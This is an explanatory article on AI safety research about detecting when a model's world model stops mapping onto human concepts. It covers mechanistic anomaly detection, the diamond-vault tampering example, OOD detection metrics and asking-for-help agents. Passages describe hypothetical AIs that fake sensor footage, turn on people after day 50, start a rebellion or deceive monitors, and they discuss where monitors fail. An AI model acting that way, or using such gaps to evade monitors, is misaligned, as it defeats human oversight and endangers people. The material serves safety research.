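# Telling harmless novelty from a real breakdown in how an AI's world model maps onto human concepts

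## How a human concept maps onto an AI's world model, and what a new case can do to the mapping

An AI system's world model is the internal representation it uses to predict what will happen. People describe the world in terms of things like diamonds, thieves and locked rooms, but a strong predictor may instead track arrangements of atoms, or quantities that no language has a word for. To ask such a system a question in human terms, people need a *correspondence*, a translation that takes a state of the world model and returns the value of a human concept, such as "yes" or "no" for "the diamond is safe".

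People can check the mapping between an AI's world model and a human concept only on cases they already understand. Once deployed, the AI encounters cases nobody checked. Most of these are *benign novelty*, where the mapping still holds however odd the case looks. In a *breakdown*, the mapping gives a wrong value, or the concept has no settled value for that case. A detector that reacts only to newness will flag both. It is an open problem in AI safety whether any detector can flag only the breakdowns, and researchers disagree about it at a fairly basic level.

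### The diamond in the vault

The usual example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the general problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. ARC's follow-up post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, works through the example in detail.

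A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and an AI predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner cares about the pictures only because she wants to know whether the diamond will still be there. Ordinarily, the cameras show the diamond if it is there and show it missing if it is gone. But if somebody tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake in the diamond's place, the pictures can still show a diamond after the real one is gone, and even a perfect forecast of them can be useless to her.

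Training an AI to answer its owner's question directly, with rewards for right answers, may not make it honest, because the owner can grade only what she can see. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable "latent" for a person who has no direct access to it. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather using readings from a weather station, until one day the wind gauge jams and stays at "no wind". Suppose one system has learned to repeat the gauge reading and another to estimate the wind. They give the same answers until the gauge jams, so grading those answers cannot tell the systems apart. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is never wrong. Giving people all the AI's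 data does not necessarily help either. In another of their examples, a drone's operator receives exactly the same laser-ranging points as the drone but cannot interpret them.

ARC proposes to look at how the AI arrives at its prediction, a method called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. The method starts with a *trusted set* of examples in which the diamond appears safe and really is. It identifies the *mechanism* behind the appearance, meaning the chain of causes or computation steps that produces it, and flags any new case in which the same mechanism is not at work. "Mechanism" has no agreed formal definition, which is a weakness of the method. ARC concedes that it lacks an adequate notion of "explanation" and describes finding one as a research goal.

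The older and simpler alternative is *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Its results can differ from those of a check on how the model processes the input because, as ARC points out, a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or a very strange input normally.

### Two routes that must agree

A branch of causality research has made precise what it means to translate between a fine description and a coarse one. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its causes. An intervention sets a variable by hand to see what follows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an informal definition of abstraction between such models. One model is a *causal abstraction* of another if it ignores some of the other's distinctions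 in a causally consistent way.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this with an election. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for every voter, which allows 2⁹⁹ patterns of votes. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 whose members react to the advertisements alike. It keeps only each group's total and the winner, which leaves 39,304 combinations of totals. If the campaign airs the first advertisement, we can predict the totals (or the odds of each total, since chance plays a part) by working out all 99 votes in the fine model and adding them up by group, or by using the coarse model directly. If the two predictions agree whatever the campaign airs, the coarse model has kept all the detail needed to predict how the advertisements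 affect the totals and the winner.

In notation simplified from Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, the condition reads:

τ(F(s, a)) = C(τ(s), ω(a))

Here s is a fine state, a is an action, F is the fine model's prediction, and C is the coarse model's. τ translates states and ω translates actions. The left side is the translation of the fine model's prediction, and the right side is what the coarse model predicts from the translated state and action. In the vault, F is the AI's world model, τ is the correspondence, and C is the owner's common sense that diamonds stay where they are unless someone moves them. The correspondence holds where the two sides agree.

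Exact agreement is rare outside toy examples. Beckers and colleagues define an approximate version of abstraction to allow for this, citing the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful. A more serious limitation is that every abstraction covers only a list of permitted interventions. In the election example, the campaign can only air advertisements, so if someone bribes voter number three, the coarse model has no counterpart for that act. A short list can hide large differences between models. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models, each of which passes an earlier form of the test as a transformation of the other, because the test covers only one situation and no interventions.

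A trusted set without tampering poses the same danger. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the monitor shows a diamond" fit such a set equally well, because they agree in every case it contains.

### The validity region

The set of states in which a correspondence gives the right value of the concept is its *validity region*. Research on causal abstraction uses similar ideas. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) sorts abstractions by the environments in which the two routes agree, where an environment is a probability distribution over background conditions. Some abstractions hold in a single environment. Others hold in every possible environment, but nobody can learn these, since that would take data from infinitely many environments. The paper aims for abstractions between these extremes by starting from one observed environment, drawing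 a ball of nearby environments around it, and looking for the translation with the smallest worst-case error in that ball.

For a real neural network, the region of inputs where a mapping holds can be surprisingly small. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to evaluate logical expressions in a format that allows only 64 of them. They tested simple hypotheses about which intermediate result the network holds at its tenth layer by transplanting internal values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the hypothesis predicted. The network answered all 64 inputs correctly, but the single hypotheses they compared held without exception on about half of the inputs or fewer. Combinations that used different hypotheses for different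 inputs reached 75% in one comparison and 88% in another. The search for these subsets of inputs was greedy and may have missed larger ones. Even so, the results show that a network can answer every input correctly without a given translation of its internals holding for all of them.

The ball that Felekis and colleagues draw contains everything close enough to the data. There is no reason to expect a validity region to be ball-shaped, and a made-up example of a vault shows how much the region and the ball can differ.

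In this example, the fine state consists of 1,002 yes-or-no facts. A thousand record which ceiling lamps are lit, one records whether the monitor shows live pictures or an old recording of the diamond, and one records whether the diamond is in the vault. The correspondence is "the diamond is in the vault if the monitor shows it". The camera needs fifty lit lamps to produce a recognisable picture. The trusted set contains every state with live pictures and at most ten dark lamps, whether or not the diamond is in the vault. The distance between two states is the number of facts on which they differ.

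If 900 lamps fail, the nearest trusted state is 890 facts away, yet the correspondence still gives the right answer. If instead the lamps are back on, the diamond is gone and the recording is playing, the nearest trusted state is an empty vault with live pictures. That state differs in only one fact, but the correspondence now gives the wrong answer. An alarm sensitive enough to go off at a distance of one will go off for every state outside the trusted set. Counting the recording switch as a thousand lamps would separate the two cases, but choosing that weight requires already knowing what breaks the correspondence.

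The toy vault also has an awkward state in which the diamond is in place but the recording is playing anyway. The correspondence gives the correct answer, "yes", so the state belongs to the validity region. But the answer is correct only by luck. If someone then takes the diamond, the two routes give different answers, because the owner's common sense implies that the diamond is gone while the monitor still shows it. Under a strict reading of the definition, a detector that flags this state raises a false alarm, though few owners would object to it.

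### Four cases

Four changes to the vault cover most of what is in dispute.

When the owner replaces the lamps with bluer ones, every pixel on every camera changes. This is benign novelty because the diamond stays where it was and its light reaches the cameras by the same path as before.

*New defence.* Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond on any of the trusted days, but tonight a thief comes and the AI stops him with a new defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never operated in the trusted set, so the novelty lies among the causes of the concept. The diamond still produces the camera image in the usual way, so the correspondence holds. This novelty is also benign, but ARC worries that its own detection method might treat such a defence with the same suspicion as sensor tampering. One proposed remedy is to check only the part of the causal chain that runs from the concept to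 the evidence.

In the faked-images case, the thief takes the diamond and feeds the cameras' monitor a picture of it. A mapping that uses the pictures, or any internal quantity that has so far moved in step with them, returns "safe". This is a simple kind of breakdown, in which the link between the concept and the evidence has broken. The concept itself is still clear, since anyone who opened the vault would agree that the diamond is gone.

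If a machine destroys the diamond and then rebuilds it, atom by atom, in the same spot, a jeweller would say the diamond is safe, since no test could detect a difference. Someone who inherited it from her grandmother might disagree. The mapping breaks down here without any deception. The AI may know the history of every atom and still have no right answer to give, because people never settled what "the diamond" means in such a case.

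ARC discusses a case similar to this last one, in which a robber swaps the diamond for a replica with every atom in the same position. ARC treats the swap as an abnormal mechanism. Normally the atoms stay in place because their arrangement withstands small disturbances, but in the swap a huge disturbance happens to leave the arrangement unchanged. This seems correct and is a reason to flag the case, but it doesn't settle what the owner should conclude after investigating.

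*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) allows the translation τ to be a partial map, which has no value for some fine states, and mentions the option of sending those states to a special "undefined" value. The hard part is getting a translation to return "undefined" when a concept no longer applies. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) considers raising the temperature of a gas by giving one molecule an absurdly high velocity and leaving the others alone, which may well be physically impossible. A formula that averages over the molecules would still return a number for that state. Likewise, a correspondence for "the diamond is safe" might return "yes" for the rebuilt diamond with no sign of a problem. Some researchers would rather extend the concept to such cases, or split it in two, than treat them as errors.

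### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Research on image classifiers has its own way of dividing up novelty. Write x for an input and y for its label, P_tr for probabilities in the training data and P_te for probabilities at test time. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give these definitions:

- *Covariate shift*: P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x), while P_tr(y|x) = P_te(y|x). The inputs change, and the right label for any given input does not.
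- *Semantic shift*: Y_tr ∩ Y_te = ∅, where Y_tr and Y_te are the sets of labels in training and at test time. Every test label had probability zero in training.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of covariate and semantic shift. A change from photographs to cartoons is a covariate shift. Showing an airplane to a classifier whose only classes are cats and dogs is a semantic shift, and the classifier cannot label it correctly.

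The distinction between covariate shift and semantic shift only partly matches the one between benign novelty and breakdown. To see this in the vault example, let x be the camera pictures and y the answer to "is the diamond safe?".

| Case | Do the pictures change? | Does a given picture keep its right label? | Do the old labels still suffice? | Nearest type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lighting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covariate |
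| New defence | Yes, if the thief is in view | Yes | Yes | Covariate |
| Faked images | No, if the fake is good | No | Yes | Neither |
| Rebuilt diamond | Hardly | Unsettled | Arguably not | Semantic, loosely |

The faked images are the worst misfit. A perfect fake leaves P(x) unchanged, while the probability that the diamond is safe, given a picture of it, drops from nearly one to zero. A detector with access only to the pictures can't detect this change. It would need something else, such as the AI's internal representation of the theft.

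The new defence fits the definition of covariate shift only because of what the input x stands for. Suppose x records just that a thief has entered the vault, and suppose earlier break-ins always succeeded. The defence then raises the probability of "safe" given that x, but the second half of the definition requires this probability to stay the same.

The rebuilt diamond is less like semantic shift than it appears. Everyone agrees that the airplane is an airplane, and the classifier merely lacks the word. There is no such agreement about the rebuilt diamond. Image research also has unsettled cases. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier for dogs and vehicles that is shown a cat. If it has in effect learned "animal", the cat is only an unusual example of a known class, but if it has learned "dog", the cat is something new. They left classes with this kind of ambiguity out of their image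 collection. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but high scores on such a benchmark are therefore little evidence of how well a method handles cases like the rebuilt diamond.

A newer definition in the same literature comes closer to the validity region. In what Yang and colleagues call failure detection, an input counts as out-of-distribution exactly when the model mislabels it, regardless of the input's source.

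### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector typically gives each case a score and flags the case if the score passes a threshold. A *false alarm* is a benign case that it flags, and a *missed case* is a breakdown that it doesn't flag. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a single pair of error rates depends as much on the threshold as on the detector.

Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case as more anomalous than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If four normal cases score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two anomalous cases score 3.5 and 5, the anomalous case scores higher in seven of the eight possible anomalous-normal pairs,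 so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

A detector's AUROC depends on which cases count as normal. In the toy vault, with distance from the trusted set as the score, every trusted state scores 0 and the stolen diamond with the recording scores 1. The detector therefore has an AUROC of 1 if the trusted states are the normal cases. But the harmless vault with 900 dark lamps scores 890, so the AUROC falls to 0 if that vault is the normal case. A published AUROC near 1 is evidence of selectivity only if the normal cases included benign novelty.

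In medicine or security, a "positive" is the thing one is looking for, but many OOD papers, including that of Yang and colleagues, count normal inputs as positive and novel ones as negative. This changes the meaning of a common measure, the "false positive rate at 95%" (FPR95). Under this convention, the researcher sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass as normal, and the "false positives" are the novel inputs that also pass. The choice of convention doesn't affect the AUROC, because reversing both the labels and the direction of the score leaves it unchanged.

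Suppose a paper reports an FPR95 of 40% for a detector tested on 1,000 normal and 1,000 novel images. The threshold was chosen so that the detector would flag 5% of the normal images, which gives 50 false alarms. The 40% is the share of novel images the detector let through, 400 in all. A reader who mistakes the 40% for the false alarm rate overstates that rate eightfold. Whether those 400 count as missed cases depends on what they show. The detector failed if they are airplanes shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, but it was right to let them through if they are sketches of cats and dogs that the classifier labels correctly.

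## The view that every unfamiliar mechanism should be flagged

A detector could flag every case in which the AI reaches its answer by a mechanism absent from the trusted set. This policy produces false alarms when the mechanism is harmless, but its supporters think that is acceptable because nobody has to describe a breakdown in advance.

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu compared the policy to quality control. Factory inspectors may be unable to define a bad widget, but if they know that the average widget is good, they can reject any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Xu would like to do this with an AI's reasoning, because an AI can fake measurements of the outcome, as in the vault. Even if an AI killed everyone and hacked every camera and heartbeat sensor to show healthy people, the reasoning behind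 this might still differ from its reasoning in training.

Xu and Filan also discuss an AI that checks the date each day, behaves well until day 50 and then turns on people. If training ends on day 40, the AI will have behaved well throughout. But any complete explanation of that behavior has to include the fact that the date check always came out the same way. On day 50 it comes out differently, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector raises a flag, without anyone having to know what the AI will do next.

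Once a case is flagged, ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on that case, or having people oversee such cases. If operators use an AI's predictions to choose between plans, they can avoid any plan under which the diamond might appear safe for an abnormal reason. ARC admits that retraining may be inadequate when the stakes are high, since even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and that people may be unable to judge a case even after a detector flags it.

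Some experimental evidence supports watching for novelty as well as for known kinds of harm. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise unsafe conversations with a language model. They left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data, including scheming, extreme flattery and lies about failed calls to software tools. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a classifier alone caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar misbehaviour on average. Adding a detector that measures how far a conversation's internal activations lie from those of safe training conversations raised this to 44.8%. The detector flags unfamiliar activations and does not identify mechanisms, so it is only a rough stand-in for what ARC wants. No method tested caught even 20% of the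 insecure code or the lies about tool calls.

The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the combined monitor's false alarm rate on these conversations fell to 7.6%, and its average catch rate stayed at 44.8%. This is good evidence that developers can reduce some false alarms through training, but the case was favourable because all 500 test conversations were unfamiliar in the same way, and a few examples could cover them. The benchmark contains no misbehaviour in Swahili, so it cannot show whether the added training data made the monitor more likely to miss harm in that language.

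### The epsilon rule

Even if a trusted set contains no tampering, tampering may have had a small probability in the situations the set came from. A full explanation of why the diamond appears safe will then include a few bad reasons among the good ones, and nobody knows which ones are bad. Paul Christiano proposed a rule for this problem in the appendix to ARC's post.

In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. The rule works as follows:

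1. Choose a small number ε (epsilon) that is at least as large as the share of all the bad reasons together.
2. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect, so that its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
3. For a new case in which the diamond appears safe, work out what fraction of that appearance each plausibly good set explains, and take the lowest fraction.
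4. Flag the case if some plausibly good set fails to explain it.

The true set of good reasons is always one of the plausibly good sets, because the bad reasons make up at most ε. Nobody knows which one it is, so the rule takes the worst case over all the plausibly good sets.

Suppose there are four reasons with shares of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and ε is 0.02. A plausibly good set must then add up to at least 0.98. Only the set of all four reasons, at 1.00, and the set of the three most common, at 0.99, qualify, because leaving out any of those three brings the total to 0.91 or less. Both sets explain any case that arises from one of the three common reasons, so the rule lets it through. The smaller set does not explain a case that arises from the 0.01 reason, so the rule flags it. The rule also flags a trick that nobody has listed, because it belongs to neither set.

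More generally, if the shares add up to 1, the rule flags a reason exactly when its share is at most ε, since only then can a plausibly good set leave it out. The rule flags every bad reason, because no bad reason's share is larger than the combined share of all bad reasons. It also flags every good reason whose share is at most ε.

That condition can fail badly. ARC imagines that a billion equally important factors make the diamond appear safe, perhaps a billion types of object permanence, and that ε is one in a billion. A plausibly good set can then leave out any one factor. When the diamond stays put because of "object permanence type 79927168", the rule cannot distinguish this from tampering. The same is true of every other type, so the rule flags every case, although at most one in a billion is bad.

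ARC considers this kind of failure mild and manageable. Its two remedies are to ask the AI for plans whose mix of reasons resembles the normal one and to make ε smaller. But people need grounds for a smaller ε. If they check n cases and find no tampering, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that tampering occurs in less than about 3/n of cases. To justify an ε of one in a billion by inspection alone, they would have to check about three billion cases.

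The rule also depends on what counts as a set of reasons. ARC stresses that choosing a set has to be like picking terms out of a sum. If people could label individual cases good or bad at will, the test would no longer distinguish between cases.

### When new cases come from the same distribution

Xu splits mechanistic anomaly detection into two problems, depending on whether new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted set. If they do, Xu argues, flagging every new mechanism is practical. A mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million cases should appear in a million trusted samples, so the detector will treat it as normal. The false alarm rate should therefore be about one over the size of the trusted set, and developers can lower it by collecting more trusted samples.

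This works for any single mechanism, but the total depends on how many rare mechanisms there are. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard tool, puts the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind at about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of samples.

The following calculation, which neither Xu nor ARC makes, applies the estimate to ARC's billion equally likely kinds and Xu's million samples. A million draws from a billion kinds include only about 500 repeats, so roughly 999,000 kinds turn up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is therefore 999,000/1,000,000, or 99.9%. The exact formula, (1 − 1/10⁹) raised to the power 10⁶, gives the same answer. Xu's argument implies about one false alarm in a million cases, but here nearly every case would be a false alarm, even though the distribution has not changed.

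A similar calculation shows when Xu is right. With n trusted samples, a kind causes the most false alarms if its probability is about 1/n, which makes it rare enough to be missing from the trusted set but common enough to appear later. Such a kind adds about 1/(2.7n) to the false alarm rate, so with K kinds the rate is at most about K/(2.7n). A thousand kinds and a million samples would give at most one false alarm in 2,700 cases, which might well be tolerable.

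The number of mechanisms depends heavily on what counts as a separate one. Filan asked about an AI journalist that has to report on a sudden mutiny unlike anything in its first million samples. Xu replied that nearly every input is new in some respect, and that an AI copes by applying the same reasoning to many different inputs. If it has learned to add, it can use the same algorithm to add larger numbers than it has ever seen, and this should not count as a new mechanism. Counted this way, there may be far fewer than a billion mechanisms.

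Filan objected that counting mechanisms coarsely can also hide the bad cases. A person learning chess is reasoning as before only if the reasoning is described at a very high level, and at that level an AI that always waits until it can take over is also doing the same thing throughout. Xu called this objection extremely valid. Without an agreed definition of "mechanism", it is hard to say whether any way of counting is coarse enough to avoid constant false alarms and still fine enough to detect the takeover.

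### When the distribution changes

If the world changes, false alarms can become common even with few mechanisms. Xu gives the example of an AI that has only seen dates before a certain year and then encounters the new year. The year was constant in training, just like the check for day 50, so a detector that flags any change in a constant will flag both. Every case from 1 January onwards has the new year, so until retraining fixes this, the detector flags everything and is useless for finding a real breakdown.

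The new defence in the vault raises the same difficulty. Nobody tried to steal the diamond on the trusted days, so the defence accounts for none of the safe appearances on those days. A plausibly good set can therefore leave out the defence as well as tampering, and the rule flags both. Lowering ε does not help, because the defence's share is zero, which is below any threshold.

ARC regards this as a more severe problem than the billion reasons, but finds the approach worth pursuing. It argues that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still perform at a superhuman level, and that flagging and overseeing unfamiliar situations may be enough for some purposes, such as catching an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. This is not enough for eliciting latent knowledge, because the AI must also give right answers in new situations. ARC's main hope is to use two sensors to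 identify the diamond's safety itself, so that new defences are not flagged.

In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and people want the AI to do something drastic and unprecedented to deflect it. But an AI that used the distraction to start a rebellion would also be doing something unprecedented, and a detector of unfamiliar reasoning may flag both plans. If it does, operators who reject every flagged plan would prevent the rebellion but also stop the AI from deflecting the meteor.

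### Asking for help

In a related line of research, the AI itself asks a person what to do in unfamiliar situations. In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that such situations are inevitable and that training data often cannot resolve them. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter might later find a vase there. Its training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot cannot work out the answer by itself. If agents ask only when they are unsure, one person could supervise many of them.

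Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty, and therefore treats asking for help as part of training an aligned agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned one after deployment. In this respect, Plaut's agenda is less ambitious than ARC's programme.

The agenda has a mathematical guarantee behind it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives a series of inputs and, for each one, either acts or asks a mentor to show it the right action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over T steps. It mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. But before it acts, it compares the current input with past inputs for which the mentor chose the action it plans to take, and it asks for help if even the nearest is too far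 away.

The central assumption, which they call local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar inputs. In slightly simplified notation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action y on input x, m(x) is the mentor's action on x, and L is a constant. If the agent uses the mentor's action from another input x′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

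Under this assumption and some standard limits on the complexity of the mentor's policy, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as T grows, and the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero. Without the limits on complexity, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

Convergence may be very slow. If n numbers describe each input, then after T steps the bound on the gap between agent and mentor shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on requests grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million steps are a gap of 0.01 and 100,000 requests for n = 1, and a gap of 0.52 and about 720,000 requests for n = 10. A real agent might do better than these upper bounds, but at n = 10 they guarantee almost nothing.

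*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, in environments where some mistakes are permanent. This result also relies on local generalization.

That assumption already includes much of what a selective detector would have to provide. In the toy vault with a thousand lamps, the state where the diamond is stolen and the recording is playing differs from a trusted state in only one fact, yet treating the two alike can be disastrous. To allow for this, L must be close to 1 or higher. Since no action can raise the risk by more than 1, the assumption then barely constrains any two different states, including those that differ only in their lamps.

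Plaut answers that the assumption can hold under any suitable measure of similarity. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, a good measure would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need an explicit description of the measure, but the algorithm needs exact distances, which Plaut concedes is unrealistic. Plaut also leaves open whether existing OOD detectors compute anything like the right distances.

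### The CoinRun test

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was moved, the agent tended to miss it and carry on to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" had fitted the training equally well, much as a trusted set without tampering fits both tracking the diamond and tracking its picture. Varying the coin's position more in training made the failure less likely.

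In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin moved. They tried five triggers based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and all five did better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. An anomaly detector called Deep SVDD did better, especially when applied to the agent's internal representation of the scene, but it only matched a baseline that asked for help at random moments.

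Much better results were possible. Trinh and colleagues trained two policies to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves, which a real detector would not be allowed to do. The policy that saw the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and had learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internals do not represent the coin at all.

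Plaut's agenda reports a newer version of the experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Deep SVDD and an ensemble-based detector again failed to beat a random baseline, which this time decided at the start of each level whether to ask. One of the two best methods asked whenever the agent's confidence in its top action fell below a threshold. The other had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the agent was more likely to have asked the longer a level lasted. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the request could come too late.

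CoinRun is a difficult case for the policy of flagging every unfamiliar mechanism. The agent headed right in both training and the test, so its mechanism was probably a familiar one. If its internals contain nothing about the coin, a detector that examines only those internals will find no change. Xu's treatment of day 50 suggests a way around this. An explanation of why the agent collected coins in training has to include the fact that the coin was always at the right-hand end, which is no longer true once the coin moves. But such an explanation must cover the game's levels as well as the network, and someone must first choose coin collecting as the behavior to explain.

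## The view that only the link between concept and evidence should be checked

A detector that flags every unfamiliar mechanism would block a new way of deflecting a meteor as well as a rebellion. In the interview with Filan, Xu proposes checking only part of the explanation. The diamond should appear on camera for the "normal reason", meaning a mechanism that was active in training, but it may be in the vault for any reason.

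Whatever protects the diamond causes it to be in the vault, which causes the cameras to show it. Under Xu's formula, the detector checks only the second step, from the diamond to the cameras. An unprecedented meteor shield passes because people survive and the cameras film them as usual. The detector flags a plan that lets everyone die and feeds old footage to the cameras, because that plan changes the step being checked.

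A commenter on ARC's post, Vaniver, objected that the important cases look more like inventing a cancer cure. If no drug has cured a cancer before, nobody can ask whether a new drug cures it "for the normal reason". Vaniver suggested that "the patient is healthy" might still have a normal reason behind it. Christiano agreed, saying that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but could stay healthy for a new one. Vaniver doubted that this would help with designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy. The doubt seems justified, because people have plenty of trusted examples of healthy patients on camera but none of a working Dyson sphere.

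### The chess game against the devil

Filan had warned that a description broad enough to cover new plans may also cover "wait until you can take over". To press the point, he imagined an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls against robbers. Then the devil tells the AI that it can keep the diamond only by playing him at chess. Xu conceded that a chess game is probably a different mechanism from a wall.

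Xu first tried dividing the system into a policy that proposes an action, a predictor that forecasts what the cameras will show, and a recogniser that looks for a diamond in the forecast. A detector that leaves out the policy never picks up the chess. Filan replied that somebody would have to either find these parts inside one large network, which looks about as hard as finding mechanisms, or build the network in separate parts from the start. Xu wanted to do neither, and proposed using an outside predictor as good as the policy's own. He could not say how anyone would know it was as good, and did not find the idea particularly plausible.

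The formula itself is more defensible than that first attempt. An AI that behaves well for 50 days and then seizes power may be following one policy throughout, but if it fakes the camera footage on day 50, the footage shows healthy people for a new reason. The detector can flag this change without classifying the AI's plans. But it has to examine the forecast before the AI acts, so the forecast must be honest. Filan raised the possibility that a supposed predictor is trying to fool people. Xu's simplest version assumes that it isn't, an assumption he called unrealistic.

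### Two sensors

Applying the formula requires locating the diamond in the chain. ARC thinks this is hopeless with a single sensor. The normal reason for a camera to show a diamond includes the diamond, the light, the lens and the absence of thieves, and nothing marks one of these as the thing the owner cares about. ARC therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond and looks for the point where the causal histories of the two sensors meet.

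Xu's version has simple numbers. The diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors had nothing to do with each other, both would be on in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. In fact both are on in 50%, because the diamond drives both. The excess is the covariance of the two sensors:

Cov(camera, plate) = P(both on) − P(camera on) × P(plate on) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

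A yes-or-no fact with probability p has variance p(1 − p). For the diamond's presence this is also 0.25, so variation in the diamond's presence accounts for all of the covariance.

At least in this covariance form, the method also needs trusted cases where the vault is empty and the sensors correctly show that. If the diamond is there in every trusted case, both sensors are always on. Independence already predicts that both will be on 100% of the time, so there is no excess for a common cause to explain.

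Real sensors also make mistakes. Suppose each one wrongly reports a diamond in one of every thousand empty vaults, independently of the other. Both then err together in one of every million. An explanation of the joint readings can leave out these double errors and still account for all but about a millionth of the readings. ARC hopes that it can likewise leave out tampering with both sensors.

### The constrained search

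The detector looks for the explanation least favourable to the new case, as in the epsilon rule, but with an extra condition:

1. Take "the camera and the plate both show the diamond" as the effect. Consider every partial explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of this effect on the trusted set. Xu's example figure is 99.9%.
2. Keep only those that also explain the camera's reading on the new case, and the plate's reading on the new case, each taken separately.
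3. Among these, find the one that explains the least of the joint reading on the new case.
4. If even this one explains the joint reading, let the case through. If it doesn't, flag the case.

The added condition, step 2, reduces the number of explanations searched, so the minimum in step 3 either stays the same or rises. It can therefore cancel an alarm but cannot cause one.

A partial explanation is a selection of links from a causal graph. Some links run from the absence of theft, or from a clever defence, to the diamond's safety. Others run from the diamond's safety and from tampering to each sensor. Two more run to the correlation between the sensors, one from variation in the diamond's safety and one from variation in tampering. To meet the 99.9% requirement, an explanation must include the link from the diamond's safety to the correlation, but it can omit the link from tampering to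 the correlation because tampering was negligible on the trusted set.

| New case | What explains each sensor separately | Is the joint reading explained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Nobody steals the diamond, so it is safe | Yes, through the compulsory link | Passes |
| Clever defence | The defence works, so the diamond is safe | Yes, through the compulsory link | Passes |
| Tampering | The robber fakes the camera and fakes the plate | No, the search drops the optional link | Flagged |

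The epsilon rule alone would flag the clever defence. But step 2 forces the search to keep the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, and once the diamond is safe according to the explanation, the joint reading follows.

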